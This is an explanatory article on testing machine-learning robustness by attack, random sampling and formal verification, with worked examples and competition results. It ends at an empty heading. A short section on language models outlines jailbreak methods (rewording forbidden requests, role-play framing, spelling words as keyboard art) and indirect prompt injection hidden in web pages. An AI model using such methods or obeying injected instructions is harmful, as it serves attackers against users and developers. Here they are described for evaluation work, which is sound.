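# Testing adversarial robustness by attack and by sampling: speed, missing guarantees and the choice of parameters

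## What a sample-based robustness test measures

An adversarial robustness test checks whether small changes to a machine-learning model's input can cause the model to make errors. A sample-based test tries a finite number of altered inputs on the model and counts the failures. The altered inputs come either from an attack, which is an algorithm that searches for harmful changes, or from a random number generator. The main alternative, formal verification, tries to prove that no allowed change causes an error. A sample-based test does not prove this, because it leaves almost all of the allowed changes untried.

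Most of the methods were developed on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed changes to correctly classified pictures that were too faint for a person to notice but made the network misclassify them. In one set of photographs, the network classified every altered picture as an ostrich. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". The basic idea is somewhat older, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces work on fooling simple spam filters back to 2004.

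### One classifier and one image

Take a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a much-used research collection of pictures in ten classes. It has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so to the classifier it is a list x of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Write f(x) for the classifier's answer and y for the right one. The tester chooses a way of measuring the size of a change δ and a largest permitted size ε, the perturbation limit. An adversarial example is then an altered picture x + δ with

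$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

Many authors also require that the classifier gets the original x right. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* why the size of the change is limited. A small enough change should not alter the picture's true class, so if it produces a wrong answer, the classifier is at fault. Without a limit, a tester could substitute a picture of something else and count that as an attack.

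A norm measures the size of a change to the input, and four are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ0 "norm" (strictly speaking not a norm) counts how many values changed.

Different norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Shifting each of the 3,072 values by 0.03 produces a change of size 0.03 in ℓ∞, about 1.7 in ℓ2, about 92 in ℓ1 and 3,072 in ℓ0. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 produces a change of size 1 in all four norms. An ℓ∞ test with a limit of 0.03 therefore allows only the first change, while an ℓ0 test with a limit of 1 allows only the second. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, includes the norm and the limit in the specification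 of robustness. It adds that neither ℓ∞ nor ℓ2 perfectly models what people see.

For any given picture there is some smallest change, δ*(x), that produces an error. Its size is the distance from the picture to the nearest point where the classifier's answer turns wrong, and for a picture the classifier already gets wrong it is zero. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test pictures whose distance exceeds ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it, for N test pictures, as

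$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\|\delta^*(x_i)\| > \varepsilon\,\big],$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Plotted against ε, this gives the robustness curve, which starts at ordinary accuracy when ε is 0 and falls from there.

Suppose five pictures have distances 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. Ordinary accuracy is 80%, and robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 is 40%, since only the last two distances exceed 0.03. Testers usually can't compute these distances exactly. An attack finds a harmful change, but not necessarily the smallest one. If the smallest change it finds for the third picture has size 0.04, the tester records that picture as safe at 0.03 and reports a robust accuracy of 60%. Errors of this kind can only raise the reported figure, so an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

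### The worst change and the random change

So far the question has been whether any harmful change exists within the limit. Random sampling goes after something else, namely how often a change drawn at random does harm. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sets the two apart and defines the random-case quantity as a probability. In a common version, which compares the model's answer with the true class, it reads

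$$R(x,\varepsilon) = \Pr_{\delta \sim P}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big],$$

where P is a stated distribution over the changes of size at most ε. The tester draws a few hundred or a few thousand changes from P and reports the share that leave the answer right.

A toy classifier shows how much the results of an attack and random sampling can differ. It adds up the 3,072 values of a picture, half with a plus sign and half with a minus sign, and labels it "cat" when the total is above zero. Suppose a cat picture scores 10. An attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 shifts every value by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the total, reducing it by about 92. A limit of 0.0033 would have been enough to change the label. If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 0.03, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by about 1.7, which is 0.03 times the square root of 3,072.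 A drop of 10 is six times that size and occurs roughly once in a billion draws. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that rare even once.

The square root also appears beyond the toy example. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved that for a typical linear classifier with d input values, random noise must be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of order √d before it regularly causes errors. They extended the result to neural networks whose decision boundary, the surface where the answer flips, is nearly flat close to the picture. The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and nearly 400 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. One exception is a classifier that uses only one input value, which has no such gap under the ℓ∞ norm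 because noise in the other values cannot cancel the noise in that one.

Experiments agree with the theory that random changes cause fewer errors than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues reduced networks to 0% accuracy on handwritten digits with computed changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise about sixteen times stronger made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. On photographs of aeroplanes and cats, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found that most random changes five times the size of a known adversarial change caused no error.

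*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of test on the same models. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results for one architecture, trained either normally or on adversarial examples made with PGD, an attack that follows the model's gradients. The attack column comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The noise is uniform within the stated limit.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Right under noise of 0.03 | Noise of 0.08 | Noise of 0.12 |
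|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 76.19% | 47.07% |
| On PGD examples | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 97.89% | 94.85% |

The normally trained model is close to perfect by one measure and has no robustness at all by the other. (The contradiction cannot run the opposite way for the same picture and the same allowed changes: if no harmful change exists, no random draw can hit one.)

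The noise columns cover only pictures that the model classifies correctly before any noise is added, while the attack column covers all pictures. Counting the initially misclassified pictures as failures reverses the ranking at a noise limit of 0.03, where the normally trained model scores about 92.6% and the other model 83.5%. At 0.08 the other model leads again, with 82.1% against 72.3%.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a spectrum from average to worst-case performance, with a requirement in the middle that the model be right on all but a small proportion of changes. In the *PRBench* results, 89.82% of the pictures that the normally trained model classifies correctly remain correctly classified under at least 99% of random changes at a limit of 0.03.

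Researchers disagree about whether to test for the worst case or for the probability of failure. Zhao holds that the worst case belongs to security work, and that in a benign setting it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks are useful even without an adversary, because a determined search that fails to break a system is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't break it either. Both points seem right, but their weight depends on the setting. An adversary does not draw inputs from P, so a low failure rate on random samples provides little assurance against one. If the concern is a dirty camera lens, a score of 0% under attack is almost no indication of how often the system will err.

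The random-case answer is also only as good as the choice of P. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tested a network on microscope images of bowel tissue. The network kept the right answer 77.03% of the time under changes in colour saturation and 40.20% under motion blur. Blur of this kind is not a small change in any of the four norms, so a test built on those norms alone would not have included it.

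### What the attack can see

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they need. With white-box access, the tester has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model and shows which direction increases the error for each of the 3,072 values. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best single step, judging by the gradient alone, moves every value by the full permitted amount in its harmful direction, as the attack on the toy classifier did.

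With black-box access, a tester can only query the model by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. If the model returns a score for each class (score-only access), an attack can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. Changing one value at a time would take thousands of queries for a single estimate, so practical methods use sampling that needs fewer queries.

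*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that an attack can work even when the model returns only its final answer (label-only access), which leaves the attacker no gradient to follow. The paper's Boundary Attack starts with a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and takes small random steps that bring it closer to the original photograph. It keeps a step only if the model is still wrong afterwards. On a standard ImageNet photograph classifier, the resulting changes to the original were smaller than those of two gradient-based attacks and somewhat larger than those of a third. The attack needs many queries, though NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

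The Boundary Attack draws random numbers at every step, but it is a worst-case test because it uses them to search for adversarial examples, not to estimate a rate. A random-case test is simpler and needs only the labels.

A transfer attack can get around the access problem. As *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes it, the attacker trains a substitute model, finds adversarial examples for it and tries them on the target.

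Testers who have white-box access normally use it, even when real attackers would not have it, because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, a model that is robust against an attacker who can see everything is also robust against one who cannot, while the reverse does not hold. This applies to a model's actual robustness but not always to its test results. Some models have gradients that mislead an attack, so they can pass a white-box test and still fail a black-box one.

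### Language models

Tests of language models follow the same outline. The starting input may be a request that the model's developer has forbidden, such as one for help making a weapon, which the tester alters by rewording it, framing it as role-play or adding strings of text. Or the starting input may be a harmless task, such as summarising a web page, and the tester hides an instruction in the page to see whether the model carries it out. NIST calls the first kind a direct prompting attack and the second an indirect prompt injection. In either case, an attack program can search for wordings that work, or the tester can draw variations at random. The same levels of access also apply. A tester can compute gradients for a model with published weights, while a commercial service may return only text.

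Two parts do not carry over to language models. The first is the norm, because text is discrete and the number of changed characters is a poor measure of whether the meaning has changed. NIST cites an attack that spells out a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The request keeps its meaning, though almost none of the word's original characters remain. A language-model test therefore needs stated rules about what the attacker may write and where, in place of ε.

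A sample-based test also needs a way to check for failure. A classifier's answer can be compared with the correct label, but a language model's reply needs a judge, which may be a program, another model or a person, to decide whether it really gives the forbidden help. Since language models usually pick their words partly at random, the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. Testers therefore make several attempts per case, and often report the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

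### The settings a tester has to choose

Each of these tests leaves a handful of numbers and rules for the tester to fix:

- the norm and the perturbation limit ε, or for text the rules that replace them
- the attack and its search budget, meaning the steps, restarts and queries it may spend on one input
- the number of random changes drawn per input, and the distribution they come from
- the number of test inputs
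- for language models, the number of attempts per case, and the judge

In the literature, "attack budget" can mean either the perturbation limit or the amount of searching. Scionis and colleagues use "budget" for both, with a "perturbation budget" ε and a "query budget". From here on, "perturbation limit" means ε and "search budget" means computation. Confusing the two leads to mistakes because they affect the result differently. A larger ε allows more changes, so the model's true robust accuracy falls or stays the same. A larger search budget leaves the true robust accuracy unchanged and can only lower the estimate towards it.

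## Why these tests are fast and what they cannot prove

A single adversarial example proves that a model can fail within the perturbation limit. A search that finds none proves nothing about the changes it did not try. This difference follows from a one-line inequality. Write r*(x) for ‖δ*(x)‖, the size of the smallest harmful change. A successful attack returns one particular harmful change, δ_A, which cannot be smaller than the smallest one, so

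$$r^*(x) \le \|\delta_A\|.$$

If δ_A has size at most ε, then so does the smallest harmful change, and the picture is not robust at ε. This holds however crude the attack was. Counted over all the test pictures, it makes the attack's result an upper bound on robust accuracy. (A claim about pictures outside the test set takes a further statistical step.)

A failed attack returns no δ_A, so it gives no bound on the true distance r*(x). That distance may be far above ε, or below ε in a direction the attack did not search, and the tester sees the same output in both cases. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the distance from an attack as an upper bound on the true one and relies on verification tools for exact distances.

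Formal verification can supply the missing lower bound. If a verifier, the program that does this work, proves a picture robust at some limit ε₀ and an attack succeeds at a larger one, the true distance lies between them:

$$\varepsilon_0 < r^*(x) \le \|\delta_A\|.$$

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimate the true distance with a form of binary search, raising the limit after a proof and lowering it after a counterexample. The lower and upper bounds would meet in theory, but in practice a gap remains because they try only a finite grid of limits and the verifier sometimes runs out of time or memory.

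### What each method costs

A tester can work out how much computation an attack needs before running it. A PGD run of 100 steps from one starting point takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes, regardless of the model's outputs. Doubling the steps or the restarts doubles the computation, and a bigger network increases it only by adding computation to each pass.

Testing by attack can still take a lot of computation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers. For one set of test cases, its creators first ran 100 steps of PGD from 1,000 starting points per image. This takes up to 100,000 forward and 100,000 backward passes per image, which was feasible because the networks had fewer than 80,000 parameters.

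A verifier runs until it finds a proof or a counterexample, which may take a second or longer than anyone will wait. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) checked 27 CIFAR-10 networks on 100 pictures each, with a limit of one hour per check. The checks took 558 hours of GPU time, about 12 minutes each, and some gave no answer.

### A network with two neurons

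A very small network is enough to show an attack, a cheap bound and an exact check giving different results. Its input is a single number x, and it has two hidden neurons. Each neuron is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on its input if that is positive and outputs 0 otherwise:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x+0.2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;-x-0.2),$$

$$g(x)=1-0.5\,h_1-2\,h_2.$$

The classifier classifies an input x correctly when the score g(x) is above zero. The original input is x = 0, where the score is 0.9. The perturbation limit is 1, so the allowed inputs range from −1 to 1.

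A gradient attack that starts at 0 finds that the score falls as x rises, so it moves to the right. With steps of 0.25 it arrives at x = 1 after four steps. The score there is 0.4, which is still a correct answer, and any further step would leave the allowed region. A thousand more steps would change nothing. But at x = −1 the score is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, and the classifier is wrong. The score has a peak at x = −0.2, and the attack began on the wrong side of it. (A starting point drawn at random from the region would lie on the failing side 40% of the time, so restarts would soon find this failure.)

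The simplest kind of verifier works with intervals. Over the allowed region, h₁ lies between 0 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.8, so the score is at least 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.2. Because this lower bound is negative, it neither rules out a failure nor shows that one exists.

An exact check handles the two sides of the peak separately. To the right of −0.2, the second neuron is off and the score is 0.9 − 0.5x, with a lowest value of 0.4. To the left, the first neuron is off and the score is 1.4 + 2x, which falls to zero at x = −0.7 and to −0.6 at x = −1. The smallest harmful change therefore has size 0.7.

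Smaller limits show how the three methods come apart:

| Limit ε | Attack from x = 0 | Lower bound from intervals | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No failure found | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | No failure found | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | No failure found | −1.2 | −0.6 |

The attack gives the same result in every row, although the classifier is robust in the first two and not in the third. The intervals prove robustness at 0.5 but are inconclusive at 0.6, even though no failure exists there. They are computed as if both neurons could reach their largest output together, but in this network one is always off when the other is on.

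### How a verifier reaches a proof

Better verifiers replace the intervals with straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of max(0, z) then lies on or below the line that joins its two ends:

$$\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

At a limit of 0.6 this gives h₁ ≤ ⅔(x + 0.6) and h₂ ≤ ⅓(0.6 − x). Substituting both into the score formula gives g(x) ≥ 0.4 + x/3, which is at least 0.2 everywhere in the region. The linear bounds give a proof where the intervals did not because they account for both neurons depending on the same x. Passing such bounds from layer to layer is called linear bound propagation. In a deep network, each layer loosens the bounds somewhat, and the final bound is often too loose to determine whether the network is robust.

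Verifiers reduce the slack with a method called branch and bound. They pick a neuron that could be on or off and compute new bounds for each case. A case with a positive lower bound needs no more work, and they split the others again. In the example at a limit of 0.6, one split is enough even with plain intervals, because the score is at least 0.6 in one case and at least 0.2 in the other. At a limit of 1, the left-hand case has a lower bound of −0.6 at x = −1. The verifier runs the network on that input, gets the wrong answer and returns the input as a counterexample.

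α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, combines these two ideas. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, it tunes the bounds by gradient ascent, feeds each split back into them and runs the whole computation on a GPU.

All of this requires the network's weights. Every bound in the example came from the numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 2 in its formula. In *Towards Robust Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, Rambau and Richter write out an exact alternative, a mixed-integer program with one on/off variable per neuron. They note that it takes every weight and bias as input.

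A tester who can only query the model cannot prove it robust without trying every allowed input. Suppose 10,000 allowed inputs all get the right label. Another network could give the same 10,000 answers and fail at an input between them, and the tester could not tell the two networks apart from those answers. Trying every input is possible in principle because the number of digital pictures is finite, but if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture may rise or fall by up to 8 of its 256 brightness levels, there are about 10^3,780 pictures to try.

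### Why no verifier is fast on every network

With n undecided neurons, branch and bound may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases, or about a billion for 30 neurons. Good bounds usually reduce this number greatly, but no known method always does. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but a method that quickly decided every case would also quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

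One benchmark in the 2026 contest encodes logic puzzles as networks. Each puzzle asks for true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Its first output reaches 1 only when every clause holds, and its second is positive whenever an input is not 0 or 1. Finding an input that breaks the stated property therefore amounts to solving the puzzle. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations of true/false values.

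NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though, and implies little about a given network. Four of the contest's tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 of these puzzles, the largest of which had 100 variables. An attack takes little computation because it can stop without an answer, not because it gets around the theorem.

The same 2017 work introduced a solver, practical for its time, that *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes as an extension of the simplex method from linear programming. The solver allows a neuron's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits into cases only where it has to. Katz and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that produce turn advice for aircraft. Running times ranged from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit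 of about two minutes each, most of them in under three seconds.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Eleven teams entered tools in 2026, up from eight in 2025, the year covered by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table shows its results on five of the benchmarks.

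| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN typically found counterexamples in one to two seconds, while most of its proofs took 20 to 60 seconds. The benchmark's makers had removed images whose robustness a basic verifier could easily prove, so verifiers would do better on a random set of images.

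SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant tested on the same pictures, runs PGD first and then tries bound propagation without splitting. Without a GPU, its attack found 35 failures, most of them within three seconds, which is nearly as many as the 39 found by the best tool on this benchmark. But SuperSimple proved nothing, so the tester still didn't know which of the remaining pictures were safe.

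PGD did much worse on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with failures deliberately built in to be hard for such attacks to find. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Because the cases are artificial, a score of zero on them does not show how many failures PGD misses in an ordinary network. They do show that a standard attack can find nothing even when failures exist, so a failed attack is not as good as a proof.

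Even the best verifier leaves some questions unanswered when there are many of them. Another benchmark tested α,β-CROWN on six networks, all trained in a way meant to make proofs easier, with 10,000 test pictures each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, 2,994 of the 60,000 questions timed out, using about 830 hours of computing without producing an answer.

Pictures that the verifier leaves undecided can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Two of the six networks were a standard and a wider version of the same design, tested on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. The verifier proved 66.04% of pictures robust for the standard version and left 6.58% undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The range for the wider version is 60.28% to 74.61%, which contains the first range, so either network could be more robust. A stronger attack on the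 undecided pictures could lower the upper bounds, and more time for proofs could raise the lower bounds.

### When the attacker sees only labels

A tester without access to the weights cannot prove that a model is robust, and the important measure is the number of queries an attack needs. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, study this number for an attacker who sees only the model's output labels. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training set.

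The attacker makes q queries and then commits to a change of ℓ2 size at most ε for every possible input. Głuch and Urbanke define the query complexity as the smallest q at which some attacker can cause at least half as many errors as the best white-box attack. The attacker must do this for at least 99% of the training sets that could have been drawn.

A counting argument gives the flavour of their main theorem. The answers to q yes-or-no queries can come out in at most 2^q ways, so the attacker ends up choosing among at most 2^q plans. Suppose any one plan works against at most a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced. All the plans together then cover a share of at most 2^q × s, and this has to reach 0.99. So

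$$q \ge \log_2\frac{0.99}{s}.$$

If no plan works against more than one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. As the decision boundary becomes harder to predict without seeing the training data, the largest fraction of classifiers that any one plan works against shrinks, and the attack takes more queries.

Głuch and Urbanke apply the theorem to two artificial tasks. In the first, the two classes lie on parallel line segments, and the classifier copies the label of the nearest training point. The number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training points. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby training points, so queries in one place reveal almost nothing about the boundary elsewhere.

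In the second task, the classes are two spheres, one inside the other, and the classifier is a network that squares its hidden values. For this task they argue for a lower bound proportional to the number of input values. The network is a good example of why high ordinary accuracy does not imply robustness. In earlier experiments with 500 input values, its estimated error on unaltered points was about 10⁻²⁰, yet changes of size 0.18 could make it misclassify about half of them.

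These results show that a model can have many adversarial examples even when every attacker with few queries fails, including one with unlimited computing power. A tester therefore can't rely on a small search budget. It is doubtful how far this applies to real image classifiers, because Głuch and Urbanke suspect that neural networks may be much less secure against such attackers than nearest-neighbour methods. Their suspicion fits NIST's figure of under 1,000 queries for typical recent attacks. The theorems only establish when an attack must fail, and they don't give a number of queries after which finding no adversarial examples would prove a model robust.

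### What a proof covers

A proof of robustness also has limits, because it holds for only one network, one input, one norm and one ε. In the two-neuron example, the classifier is provably robust at ε = 0.6 but fails at ε = 0.7. A proof for ℓ∞ changes of up to 1/255 does not cover changes of 2/255, or a rotated picture unless the rotation changes no pixel by more than 1/255.

Some verifiers may also finish without deciding anything. Researchers call a verifier complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time and memory, and incomplete if it may return "unknown". SuperSimple and the interval method above are both incomplete. The distinction matters less under a time limit, because a complete verifier can run out of time before it reaches an answer. On one benchmark of traffic-sign networks, whose internal values are mostly +1 or −1, no tool in the 2026 contest proved any of the 45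 cases. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them and did not decide the other nine.

A claimed proof can also be wrong. Verifiers have bugs, and many calculate with exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses rounded ones. The contest checks every counterexample by running the network on it but has no comparable check for proofs, so a claim of robustness stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

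This makes one result hard to interpret. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 of the small vision transformer questions, of which α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody refuted ACT's claims, but the benchmark's makers had removed most pictures for which adversarial examples could be found, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect results on other benchmarks and proved only 35 cases on CIFAR-100, against 127 for α,β-CROWN. The safer count of proved cases is 123 until someone checks ACT's proofs independently.

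SobolBox, another entrant, uses sampling and search, and sometimes reports that a property holds because it found nothing close to a violation. Its author calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers counted 204 of them as correct and also penalised the tool for two incorrect results. Random sampling can support a statistical bound on how often a model fails, but such a bound does not prove that a property holds for every allowed change.

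The remaining limit is network size. Bosman and colleagues write that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters. The 2026 results support this, although parameter count alone does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved the required property in all 18 questions about VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those questions allowed changes to only a single pixel. It also answered 20 of 21 questions about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, where only five input numbers could vary. The vision transformers were about two thousand times smaller than VGGNet16, and their makers had reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. The questions about them let every pixel change by up to 1/255, and α,β-CROWN left more than a third unanswered.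 None of the contest's networks came near the size of large language models, which are also transformers.

For a network of a few million parameters whose weights are available, a tester can combine an attack with a verifier. The attack runs first because it takes less compute, and the verifier then checks only the pictures that the attack failed to break. SuperSimple and the much more elaborate NNV both use this order. Each picture ends up broken, proved robust or undecided. For a model with billions of parameters, or one behind a commercial service, the tester can run only the attack, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy but no lower bound.

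For text, a partial solution is to verify a small component instead of the whole system. A benchmark called safeNLP does this for sentences, including questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the points into two classes. Each sentence is reworded in many ways, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the proofs don't cover the language model that produces the points. A rewording that wasn't used to build the box may fall outside it, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

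## Setting the perturbation limit and the norm

The result of an attack or a verification holds for the one norm and the one ε that the tester chose. On CIFAR-10, the usual limits are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed these values for a public leaderboard, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standard benchmark in the field.

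Each colour value in a digital picture is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move by eight brightness levels, about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 levels per value if it is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, or half the full range if it is confined to one value. These figures assume that values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, but Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, point out that some models rescale pictures to run from −1 to 1 or from −3 to 3. On a scale from −1 to 1, a limit of 8/255 allows a change of only four brightness levels.

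### Where the usual values came from

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) justified the ℓ∞ norm by the limited precision of digital images, which often discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. This argument supports an ε just below 1/255, but not one eight times larger. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice".

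Researchers chose larger limits by eye. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) stopped at 16 levels on ImageNet because people would see such changes as slight noise, if they saw them at all. The paper also chose that limit because attacks of that size already caused many errors, which is convenient for studying attacks but irrelevant to what a good model should withstand.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), an influential paper on training with PGD. They wanted the allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity and took ℓ∞ as a natural starting point, but gave no reason for choosing 8. Not everyone adopted this limit at once. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.314 in ℓ2.

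*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) calls an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 "relatively standard" for CIFAR-10. For larger images, it scales the limit roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the limit grows sevenfold, to 3.5.

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) did derive an ℓ2 limit, by giving the two allowed regions roughly the same volume. For d input values its conversion is

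$$\varepsilon_2=\sqrt{\frac{d}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon_\infty.$$

With d = 3,072 and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, this gives 0.98, almost twice the usual 0.5. The paper's own CIFAR-10 figure, 36/255 in ℓ2 for 2/255 in ℓ∞, only comes out if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. Counting all three colour values per pixel gives about 63/255. (With d = 1,024, the conversion turns 8/255 into 0.57, which is close to the conventional value, but that may be a coincidence.)

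The usual perturbation limit on ImageNet fell. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reported that 16/255 had become standard and argued that it was too large. In one of its examples, an attack at that limit erased the kerb beside a bobsled and drew faint new shapes on the white background.

Croce and colleagues write that researchers chose the thresholds in the literature so that the true label should stay the same. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked for the reasons behind the usual values and found none. Convention still strongly influences the choice. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 "similar to all previous works", but lowers the limit to 3/255 for greyscale tissue images to keep the changes faint and the labels correct.

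### Can people see the change, and does it alter the class?

Researchers can set the perturbation limit to keep changes invisible, or only to keep the picture's true class the same. The second aim permits larger changes, and papers often conflate the two.

Visibility has no sharp threshold. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered pictures side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for limits up to 8 levels and above 2.5 at 16 and 32. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people saw each picture without the original beside it. They flagged 42% of the altered pictures at 16 levels and 27.4% at 8. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka,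 2025) found that people almost always missed the smallest changes and noticed larger ones some of the time.

How visible a perturbation is depends on the attack as well as ε, so an ε that hides one attack's changes may not hide another's. In the 2026 study, ten people also looked at pictures from four attacks, all with an ε of 16 levels, and picked out the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% of those from two others.

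The distance between classes sets a ceiling on ε. If two images with different labels lie a distance D apart, then once ε reaches D/2, their midpoint is an allowed version of both, so no classifier can be right about every allowed version of both. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest such distances in several collections. In ℓ∞, they found 0.88 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. Halving these distances gives ceilings of 0.44, about 0.135 (34/255) and about 0.035 (9/255). The usual ε of 8/255 is therefore far below the ceiling on CIFAR-10 but only just below it on traffic signs.

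A perturbation below the ceiling can still invalidate a picture's label, because the picture can become ambiguous long before it turns into another picture in the collection. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures, out of 10,000, that a leading robust model got wrong under AutoAttack. It classed 727 of the altered pictures as invalid, using judgements from people and GPT-4. Leaving those out would raise the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. This is fairly strong evidence that the usual limit doesn't always preserve labels, at least for the best models, where an attack has to alter what the picture shows to succeed.

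### What the norm leaves out

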